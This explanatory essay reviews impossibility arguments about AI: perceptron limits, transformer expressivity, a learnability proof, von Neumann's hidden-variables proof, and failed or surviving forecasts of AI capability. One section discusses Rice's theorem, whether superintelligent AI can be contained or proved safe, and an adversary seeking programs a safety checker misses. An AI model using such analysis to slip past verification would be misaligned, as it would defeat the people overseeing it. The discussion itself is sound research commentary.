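with each unit giving 0 otherwise. Here $h_1$ detects whether at least one input is 1, and $h_2$ detects whether both are. The difference $h_1-h_2$ is 1 only when exactly one input is 1, so $y$ is the right answer.

Minsky and Papert (1969) proved much more general results in *Perceptrons*. Their machine examines an image with many detectors, and a threshold unit weighs the detectors' outputs. If a detector could use the whole image and carry out any computation, it could recognise anything by itself, so they studied machines with restricted detectors, such as detectors that each cover only a small region.

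Such a machine cannot determine whether a figure is in one piece. The proof uses a long figure with two ends that can each be drawn in two ways. The original figure is in two pieces. Redrawing either end joins it into one piece, but redrawing both leaves it in two. Let $S$ be the total for the original figure minus the threshold, and let $a$ and $b$ be the changes in the total from redrawing the left and right ends. No detector covers both ends, so redrawing both changes the total by $a+b$. The machine classifies the other three figures correctly only if $S\le0$, $S+a>0$ and $S+b>0$. The first and third inequalities make $b$ positive, so $S+a+b$ is also positive, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure with both ends redrawn as being in one piece. This is the same argument as for exclusive-or, with the ends of the figure as the two inputs.

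These theorems are correct. In the last chapter of the book, Minsky and Papert considered machines with more layers and mentioned their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", which no theorem supported. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a history of neural networks in astronomy, quotes them as calling it an important research problem "to elucidate (or reject)" this judgement. They also allowed that someone might discover a way to train such machines. But in a 1971 report to funding agencies, they wrote that they believed a machine with an extra layer of threshold units could do little more than a simple perceptron, though they admitted that almost nothing was known about it.

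One of the book's examples shows that this belief was wrong. *Parity* is the task of telling whether the number of black points in an image is odd, and exclusive-or is parity for two points. In a modern restatement of the book's proofs, Liu shows that a perceptron for parity needs at least one detector connected to every point. If each detector only checks whether all the points in some group are black, a perceptron that reliably computes parity for 100 points also needs a weight of at least $2^{99}$.

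Replacing those detectors with a layer of threshold units makes the task easy. The layer has 100 units, each connected to every point, and unit $k$ outputs 1 if at least $k$ points are black. A final unit adds the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. Every weight in this machine is 1 or −1. If $m$ points are black, units 1 to $m$ output 1, so the total is 1 when $m$ is odd and 0 when it is even.

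According to *Astronomia ex machina*, Rosenblatt's work had made it clear by 1962 that networks with several layers could compute functions like exclusive-or. Western researchers had no widely known way to train these networks until backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) describes a network that learned exclusive-or in 2,232 training cycles.

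Papert admitted that many people had read *Perceptrons* as a proof that neural networks had no future, although he and Minsky had shown "something much less than this". He also recalled that their intuitions had been unreliable. Both men had worked on perceptrons for years before they began the project, yet they sometimes needed years more to prove an intuition or discover that it was seriously flawed.

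Today's language models have many layers, so the intuition about layered machines was badly wrong. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls it "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That seems harsh on Minsky and Papert, who had labelled it an intuition and asked others to test it. Readers who treated it as part of the theorem made a worse mistake. It is unclear how much harm the book did. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, reports the usual story that the book discouraged research on neural networks, but also reports their reply that progress had already almost stopped for lack of theory.

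### What a transformer can work out in one pass

Modern language models are *transformers*, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates its representation of every word at the same time, based on the words before that one. The number of layers stays the same however long the text is, which limits how many reasoning steps that build on each other the model can carry out before it produces its next word.

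In earlier work, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved this limit mathematically. They showed that any problem a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Roughly, these are the problems that networks of threshold units can solve with a fixed number of layers, if the number of units grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and the task is to read a list of shuffles and say where every cup ends up. Most experts believe this task is outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can do it in one pass for lists of every length.

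A model that can use a chain of thought can write down the arrangement of the cups after each shuffle. To get the next arrangement, it only has to read the last one and apply one more shuffle. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that the benefit of a chain of thought depends on how many steps the model can write for an input of length $n$.

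| Number of written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ at most |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Slightly more at most; Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific problem where it helps |
| Proportional to $n$ | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking the cups |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly $\mathsf{P}$, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of $n$ |

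The proof that a transformer can solve every problem in $\mathsf{P}$ shows that it can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer, by writing one step for each step the machine takes.

The theorem that transformers cannot track the cups applies to a model that has to answer in one pass. Language models are transformers, but the theorem does not rule out their tracking the cups if they use a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal cite tests in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed at problems inspired by these theorems, and GPT-4 did worse as a problem required more layers of dependent steps. Those models were from 2023, and testing a model that writes out its reasoning could give a very different result.

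The proof of what transformers *can* do also needs a linking premise. It assumes an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier words, and a slight change to the standard design. It shows only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for so many steps would probably be impractical. The proof therefore doesn't show that today's language models can solve every problem in $\mathsf{P}$.

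Later work found other ways around the limit on a single pass. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can track the cups without writing anything if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the list's length. The model can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so a thousand shuffles need about ten rounds and a million about twenty. A model with a fixed number of layers may therefore manage quite long lists, although no fixed number is enough for every length. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) similarly concludes that a transformer can solve problems such as evaluating nested logical formulas if it gets more layers or more written steps as the formulas grow.

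Training may not find the weights that would let a transformer solve a task. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that, on some idealised tasks, training can produce a chain of thought that also works on problems longer than those used in training. Written steps are not always necessary, and *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) examines when a transformer can succeed without them.

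### Learning to behave like a human

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (Iris van Rooij and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that no method of learning from data can produce human-like intelligence in a practical amount of time. The paper describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and can collect as many accurate examples of human behaviour as she has time for. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia has to find a program, below a certain length, that behaves appropriately in new situations slightly more often than random choice would.

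The proof shows that a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task would also solve a puzzle about labels. The solver receives examples labelled 0 or 1 and a guarantee that either a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. She has to say which is true. With Dr Ingenia's method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program did noticeably better than a coin toss, she would know that a short program predicts every label. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that a fast solution to this puzzle would give fast solutions to every problem in a very large class called $\mathsf{NP}$. Most computer scientists believe that some of those problems have no fast solution.

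Van Rooij and colleagues then argue that real engineers have worse data and less freedom than Dr Ingenia, so their task must be at least as hard. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof requires a method that works for any pattern of situations and behaviours, including patterns that come from the label puzzle and look nothing like human behaviour. Real engineers only need a method that works for human behaviour, so their task may be much easier than Dr Ingenia's, even though she has better resources.

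File compression has a similar limit. No program can shorten every file without losing information, because there are $2^n$ files of $n$ bits and only $2^n-1$ shorter ones. Programs still compress English text very well, because it is full of patterns and they don't have to shorten random files. To apply the theorem about learning to real AI, someone would have to show that human behaviour is more like random files than like English text.

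Language models predict human writing far better than chance, while the theorem concerns programs that do only slightly better than chance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about how the difficulty grows across all possible patterns, but it is some evidence that human writing is not one of the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that writing is only part of human behaviour, and that a model may imitate it only superficially.

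Guerzhoy thinks that repairing the proof will require defining "human-like" precisely and taking account of the kinds of pattern that particular learning systems find easily. His objection shows that this proof gives no good reason to rule out human-like intelligence produced by learning from data, though it does not show that such learning will produce it.

### Rice's theorem and safe programs

Some people cite Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could ever verify that an AI system is safe. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the theorem in 1953. It states that if some programs have a certain property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, then no program can correctly determine for every possible program whether that program has the property.

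Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever open a certain valve. Take any program $P$ that has no access to the valve, and write a new program $Q$ that runs $P$ and then opens the valve. $Q$ opens the valve if and only if $P$ stops, so the checker could tell us whether any such $P$ stops. But Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every $P$, so the checker cannot exist. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) uses similar reasoning to argue that no procedure could guarantee that a superintelligent AI will do no harm.

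The theorem shows that every checker fails on *some* program, which does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C code, does what its specification requires.

Engineers who want to prove that a program is safe can design it to make the proof possible, rather than starting with an arbitrary program, and change the design if the proof fails. They can also use a checker that is allowed to return "don't know", and reject every program that gets this result. The checker will reject some safe programs, but it need never accept an unsafe one. Gabriel Melo and colleagues (2025) take this approach to AI in *Machines that Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no method can decide for every AI model whether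 it is aligned, but propose building models from components already proved safe.

Defenders of the impossibility claim can answer that a superintelligent AI is not like a calculator, because it could write and run any program. Proving it safe would then mean proving every program safe, which is impossible because some programs are unsafe. This argument assumes that the AI must be free to run any program. Engineers could instead require it to run only programs that come with a proof of safety, and have a simple checker confirm each proof. This would stop it from running some useful and harmless programs, so it might be less capable than a rival without the restriction.

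Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to a trained network that has a fixed size and reads inputs of limited length, because someone could in principle test every input, although there are far too many to test in practice. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified some properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks had 300 units each. They also showed that such problems are $\mathsf{NP}$-complete, so probably no method solves them quickly in every case. Large language models are vastly bigger, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "safe" for them. A proof about a program also assumes that the hardware works as expected. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon prove a large language model safe, but they don't settle what engineers could prove about a system designed to be verified.

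### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

A premise can go unchallenged for decades if it is part of a famous proof. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of different measurement results. Some physicists hoped that particles have *hidden variables*, further properties that determine each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that no theory of this kind could agree with quantum mechanics, and many physicists considered the matter settled.

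In quantum mechanics, the average of the sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, even if no experiment can measure both quantities at once. Von Neumann relied on the assumption that this rule also holds for a particle with hidden variables. Such a particle has a definite value for each quantity, so each average is just that value.

Spin, a magnetic property of particles, shows how much this assumes. Measuring an electron's spin along either of two perpendicular axes always gives 1 or −1, in suitable units. Measuring the quantity that quantum mechanics treats as the sum of the two spins always gives $\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$. But two values that are each 1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2, so hidden variables are impossible if the rule applies to each particle.

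But physicists have to measure the sum with a separate experiment, in which the magnet points in a third direction. Its result for one particle need not equal the sum of the results the other two experiments would have given. Only the averages over many particles have to add up. The philosopher and mathematician Grete Hermann raised this objection in 1935, but few physicists noticed. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that agrees with the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics, and in 1966 John Bell explained where von Neumann's proof had gone wrong.

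Some philosophers, including Jeffrey Bub, think von Neumann meant to rule out only some hidden-variable theories. If they are right, the mistake lies mainly with the people who took his proof to rule out all of them. In 1964 Bell also proved a limit, which, given some further assumptions, rules out hidden-variable theories in which distant events cannot influence one another instantly. Bohm's theory allows such influences, so Bell's proof does not rule it out.

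### How to read an impossibility proof

Many proofs about computing concern the worst case, while most users care about typical cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is $\mathsf{NP}$-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast for every set. David Applegate and colleagues still found the shortest route through 85,900 points in a problem from chip manufacture. The worst case matters more when an opponent can choose the input. For example, someone who wants to get a harmful program past a safety checker will look for programs on which the checker fails.

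A proof may also rule out only a perfect answer. If the distances between cities are ordinary ones, a method from 1976 always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. Similarly, a transformer could track the cups correctly on most lists even if a theorem shows that no transformer can do so on every list. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. A delivery company can tolerate a slightly longer route, but even rare mistakes may be unacceptable in a reactor's control system.

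Another useful check is to apply the proof to something that already exists. An argument that neural networks cannot recognise shapes has a false premise or proves less than people claim if it applies equally to the brain, which does recognise them. The same is true of an argument that nobody can verify an AI if it also applies to a calculator, which people can verify.

Finally, a proof about a system working alone may not apply when it has tools. Transformers can get past the limits of a single pass by writing notes or running a program, much as people use paper for long multiplication. These tools do not help with Turing's problem of telling whether programs stop. An AI system and the programs it uses together form a larger program, so no such system can solve that problem for every program.

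## Dismissed AI capabilities and what happened to them

People who say that AI will never do something rarely have a mathematical proof. Most point to what AI systems have failed at so far or argue from how the systems work, and later systems have tested many of these judgements. Forecasts recorded in advance with probabilities are better evidence of how often such judgements are wrong than a list of famous mistakes.

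### Forecasts with probabilities

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity. Among other things, they forecast when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, scored these forecasts and those on three tests of language models. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result on each question.

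| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

One result that had been given a 2.3% chance would prove little, but all four results were better than the forecasters expected. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But faster progress in language models would raise all the scores together, so the four surprises are closer to one mistake than to four. The tournament is still good evidence that both groups misjudged the speed of that progress.

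The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

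Forecasters had already underestimated progress on the MATH test once. When the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his group released it, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. In August 2021 the best system solved 6.9% of the problems. Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict later scores, and was surprised by how high their forecast for 2025 was, at just over 50%. They expected only 12.7% by June 2022, but the score that month was 50.3%. However, on a test of whether image-recognition systems can resist deliberate attempts to fool them, the best score was slightly below the forecast.

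Forecasters did better in the contest's second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the June 2023 score on MATH was 69.6%, near the middle of the range he had published a year earlier. He also judged that the AI experts in the 2022 tournament had done better than the superforecasters. In their first round of forecasts, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would pass 55% in 2024, because they had not accounted for the new model that reached 50%. Steinhardt had previously thought, based on casual conversations, that the experts were even worse than the forecasters. He suspects that they did better in the tournament partly because they had to give numbers and had a small reward for accuracy. If he is right, experts' casual claims that AI will never do something deserve less trust than their considered forecasts.

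A reader of Steinhardt's article pointed out that GPT-4 had since reached 84.3% on MATH by running its own programs. Another replied that the contest had ruled out calculators because a program can solve some problems by trying a thousand possible answers, without the reasoning those problems are meant to test. Both scores are genuine, but a score reached with programs isn't directly comparable to one reached without them.

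Experts were still expecting too little in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in a survey that closed that December, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while earlier models had solved three between them, with none solving more than one. The 2026 forecast was wrong, because it was about the highest score, but solving two more problems than the earlier models combined is weak evidence of a leap in ability.

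Some forecasts were accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the top score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. The accuracy on FrontierMath may be partly due to when people answered. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% in December 2024. That was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and people who answered afterwards gave much higher figures.

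### What Dreyfus said about chess

Famous dismissals of AI can still show where the critics' reasoning went wrong, though some critics said something narrower than people remember.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) wrote: "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". He had some evidence for this, since in 1960 a ten-year-old beginner had taken only 35 moves to beat a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research. Dreyfus has since been credited with the stronger claim that no computer would ever play good chess. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, for example, reports him as saying that formidable chess machines would forever remain science fiction.

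Dreyfus's sentence described the chess programs of 1965, and it soon went out of date. In 1967 the program Mac Hack beat him at chess. Seymour Papert's reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, has sections called "Computers Can't Play Chess" and "Nor Can Dreyfus". In 1997, the day after IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov, Dreyfus read his original passage aloud on television and complained that he had put up with a false story about it for 35 years.

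However, Dreyfus had also argued that chess programs faced a limit in principle. A good player notices that part of the board looks promising or dangerous before working out any moves. A program needs a definition of "danger", but whether a piece is in danger depends on other features of the position, and some of those depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus thought programmers could either fix the definitions in advance, which would make the program play crudely, or make them flexible, which would leave it stuck in a circular calculation.

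Deep Blue's programmers largely chose the first option. The program's definitions were crude compared with a grandmaster's judgement, but it examined about 200 million positions a second, while a human player considers fewer than a hundred before a move. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess, but he wrongly assumed that a program with cruder judgement must play worse.

Dreyfus made a bigger mistake about language. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and described one of them, which included translating natural languages and recognising varied and distorted patterns, as "totally intractable" for digital computers. Language models now translate well, and they run on digital computers. He also wrote that machines able to do these tasks "could not be digital computers", which was wrong because a digital computer can run a neural network as a program. There is a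 good defence of his criticism of the methods of the time, since neural networks do not follow the explicit rules he was attacking. He had even quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asking for a computer that worked with patterns and vague similarities.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later wrote in *Mindless Machines* that "no program using rules extracted from experts will ever surpass those experts." MYCIN, a medical program built from specialists' rules, is a better test of this claim than the chess programs Deep Blue and AlphaZero. In 1979 assessors rated MYCIN's treatment plans slightly above those of five doctors on a medical faculty, but they used only ten cases, so the result casts doubt on the claim without settling it. Deep Blue is a poor test because most of its strength came from search, and AlphaZero, which beat a leading chess program in 2017, doesn't test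 the claim at all because it learned by playing against itself. The claim also covers only one method, and researchers went on to use others.

### Arithmetic, meaning and a moving table

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". By form they meant text alone, and by meaning the connection between words and what people use them to communicate. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages that two people on separate islands send each other. Then one of the islanders faces an angry bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus could not give her useful advice, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

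"Climbing towards NLU" reported in an appendix that the language model GPT-2 did badly when given the words "Three plus five equals" to complete. It argued that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and "any pure LM", meaning any language model trained only on text. A few weeks before the paper came out, OpenAI had published its results for GPT-3, which also learned only by predicting text. After seeing some worked examples, GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions in OpenAI's test right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model had probably not memorised most of its answers.

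Bender and Koller had offered simple addition as an example of what a system that doesn't grasp meaning could not do. GPT-3's results refute their claim about arithmetic but not their claim about meaning, since someone can accept that GPT-3 adds correctly and still deny that it connects the word "eight" with anything in the world. The usual reply when a language model passes a test is that passing is not the same as understanding, and that may well be true. But it makes the claim about meaning much less useful for predicting what AI will do, because if a system can add without grasping meaning, other tasks that seem to require meaning may not require it either.

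In 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on a podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text in the world explains this. Within about a year, ChatGPT was correctly answering that the object moves, while it still worked only with text.

LeCun was probably right that few writers bother to explain this. But many describe waiters carrying trays, drinks spilling on trains and magicians pulling tablecloths from under plates, and a model that learns to predict such passages may pick up the general rule. LeCun did not allow for this when he argued that a model couldn't learn the rule because no text states it. A defender could fairly reply that answering one question correctly doesn't amount to a grasp of physics, and that a toddler learns far more by pushing things around.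 But LeCun himself chose this question as one that such a model could never get right.

### Planning and puzzles

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues wrote in 2024 that "auto-regressive LLMs cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". An auto-regressive model writes one word at a time, basing each on the words before it. It does the same amount of computing for each word however hard the problem, so Kambhampati argued that it could not be searching for a plan and must be retrieving something similar from memory.

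His group had a good test for this. In Blocksworld, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld uses the same problems, but the researchers replace the names of the actions with unrelated words, so remembered Blocksworld solutions help less. The best ordinary language model they tested solved about 63% of the Blocksworld problems and under 5% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems.

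In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Kambhampati's group found that it solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones, but only about 24% of a set of Blocksworld problems needing at least 20 moves. In late 2025 Augusto Corrêa and two colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many problems from a planning competition as LAMA, a well-known planning program. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers disguised the names in the problems, but the drop was smaller than earlier studies had found for other models.

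Kambhampati's group replied that o1 was a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", and that their claim had been about language models. They had a point, because OpenAI had changed how it trained the model, and this seems to have made the difference. But o1 still writes one word at a time and uses no outside planner, so the claim as worded covers it. The reply works only if "LLM" means a model trained by the methods common in 2023. In that case, the claim doesn't cover the models companies would release a year later, which most readers of a paper called *LLMs Can't Plan* would want to know about.

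People had a similar argument over ARC, a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet argued that language models mostly retrieve stored patterns, so bigger ones would still be unable to solve puzzles with unfamiliar rules. In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 5% of the test puzzles by itself. That December, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

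OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public ARC puzzles, which the rules allowed, so the score doesn't show how a model would do with no practice. Chollet accepted the result as a breakthrough and argued that o3 must be searching for solutions as well as retrieving them. His narrower claim about model size held up fairly well. GPT-4.5, a very large model without o3's training in reasoning, scored only about 10% in early 2025.

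By 2026 the original test was too easy for the best models. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for that model. In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which uses small interactive games without instructions. The best model scored 0.5%, so it was accurate at the time to say that language models could not play these games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% six months later with the standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's notes, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% shows progress in the models, but the further rise to 99.9% came from changing the software around the same model.

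### How long FrontierMath lasted

The mathematician Terence Tao was more careful than most critics because he gave a rough timeframe. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of its problems. Tao had seen some of the hardest ones and expected them to "resist AIs for several years at least".

Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best score on its 50 problems was about 5%. In June 2026 it released a corrected version with 43 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version that September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. These scores are for different sets of problems, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. Tao had not seen the Tier 4 problems either. But Epoch intended them to be harder than the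 ones he saw, and an AI system had solved nearly all of them 22 months after his forecast, so the forecast almost certainly failed.

Epoch AI made a more cautious estimate of what AI could do. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the problems. The share that GPT-5 had solved at least once rose more and more slowly, and seemed likely to level off below 50%. Together, all the models Epoch had tried had solved 57%, and Epoch guessed that further runs of the same models would never get beyond 70%. This estimate covered only the models of the time, so later models cannot refute it. However, faulty problems may have made the limit look lower than it was, because a model gets no credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong. The 2026 correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

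Critics also say that AI systems do well on a test because the answers were in their training data. FrontierMath gives them some reason for suspicion. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI commissioned the test and has the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch held back. Outsiders can't be sure that OpenAI didn't use them, so OpenAI's scores deserve less trust than those of companies without access.

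But leaked answers cannot explain the Olympiad result, because the 2025 problems were new. According to Nature, a project called First Proof took further precautions by asking ten researchers each to provide a question they had solved but not yet published. The team then ran the models itself, without human help, and 30 mathematicians checked the answers. In an earlier trial, people had tried their own AI systems on the problems, and nobody could confirm that the systems had worked alone. An unsolved problem is an even better test. OpenAI's model could not have copied a disproof of Erdős's conjecture from its training data, because nobody had found one.

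### Moving the goalposts

On the 1997 broadcast in which Dreyfus defended himself, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said it was time for sceptics to "start moving the goal posts". Critics have been accused of moving the goal posts ever since, whenever they respond to an AI success by demanding a harder test.

Critics sometimes have a good reason to change their test after a machine passes it. People once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, and Deep Blue showed that it did not. Anyone who had used chess as a sign of general intelligence had to find another sign. The logician Selmer Bringsjord drew this lesson, arguing, according to the Wilson Quarterly, that chess can in theory be reduced to a series of mathematical operations, so a machine that beats grandmasters is not necessarily the intellectual equal of people. A critic who had said that no machine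 would ever beat a grandmaster could not use this defence, because Deep Blue beat one. Critics can most easily avoid this dispute by saying in advance what they would conclude if the machine succeeded.

Enthusiasts can also change the standard by treating success at one task as proof of something much broader. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program played chess that Dreyfus called "poor but legal", and within a year or two a philosopher was saying that machines were "already capable of a good game".

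Whether a prediction has failed can be unclear even when nobody is trying to defend it. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses its author's January 2026 prediction that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI proofs, she concluded that the prediction had clearly failed, but when she looked more closely she found the case ambiguous. A prediction like this should specify in advance whether it counts if an AI finds the proof and people write the paper.

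### Confident predictions that came to nothing

Dreyfus was replying to optimists such as Simon, who predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. Simon also thought that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". None of his 1957 predictions had come true by 1967, and a computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997.

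Dreyfus found similar predictions across the field. In 1957 one researcher expected a device within about two years that would read a whole page at a glance. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved simple theorems in geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. Dreyfus thought that researchers had succeeded quickly with easy tasks and then assumed that hard ones would take only a little more of the same work. His explanation is persuasive, and he was right to dismiss the deadlines, but he was wrong to conclude that digital computers would never do what had been predicted.

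People have exaggerated other failed predictions, much as they did Dreyfus's remark. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He did not quite predict the end of all radiology jobs by 2021, as people now often say, but his advice was bad. Hospitals still needed radiologists, and by 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more of them than in 2016. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients and advise other doctors. Hinton later said that he had been thinking only of image analysis and had spoken too broadly.

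In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He was right about the direction but much too confident about the date. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026. That figure is self-reported and covers only Anthropic's own code, and other firms have been slower to adopt AI.

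The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also provides a record of predictions that weren't selected for being wrong. Its editors end each edition with about ten predictions for the year ahead and grade them a year later. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Even though the editors follow AI closely and look only a year ahead, they were completely wrong about a third of the time. The true record may be a little worse, because they grade their own work.

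### Dismissals that still stand

Some sweeping dismissals have not failed. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes LeCun and the computer scientist Jacob Browning, who said that no system trained only on language will come close to human intelligence, even if trained "until the heat death of the universe". The mistake about the table weakens one reason for believing this claim but does not refute it. The claim may never be clearly tested, because companies now also train their leading models on images, sound, and tasks such as writing and running programs. If one of these models matched human intelligence, LeCun and Browning could say that it had learned from more than language.

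Brookings also cites a survey from March 2025 in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. They were judging probability, with no deadline, and the question is still open. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. A researcher who answered "unlikely" could have expected general intelligence quite soon by some new method.

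The Brookings article said in July 2025 that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that could, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, independently tested agents on two questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

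These later systems cast doubt on the article's conclusion that there was "still plenty of time" to work on making very capable systems safe, though they don't refute the statement about the agents of July 2025 on which it was based. An assessment of today's systems is little help in judging how much time is left without an estimate of how fast they are improving.

### Less than one chance in a thousand

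In a 2025 forum post, a sceptic wrote that there was "essentially no chance" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032, putting the probability at significantly less than 0.1%. The sceptic defined AGI strictly, as a system that needs no more examples than a person to learn something, is at least as reliable, and handles new problems and creative work equally well.

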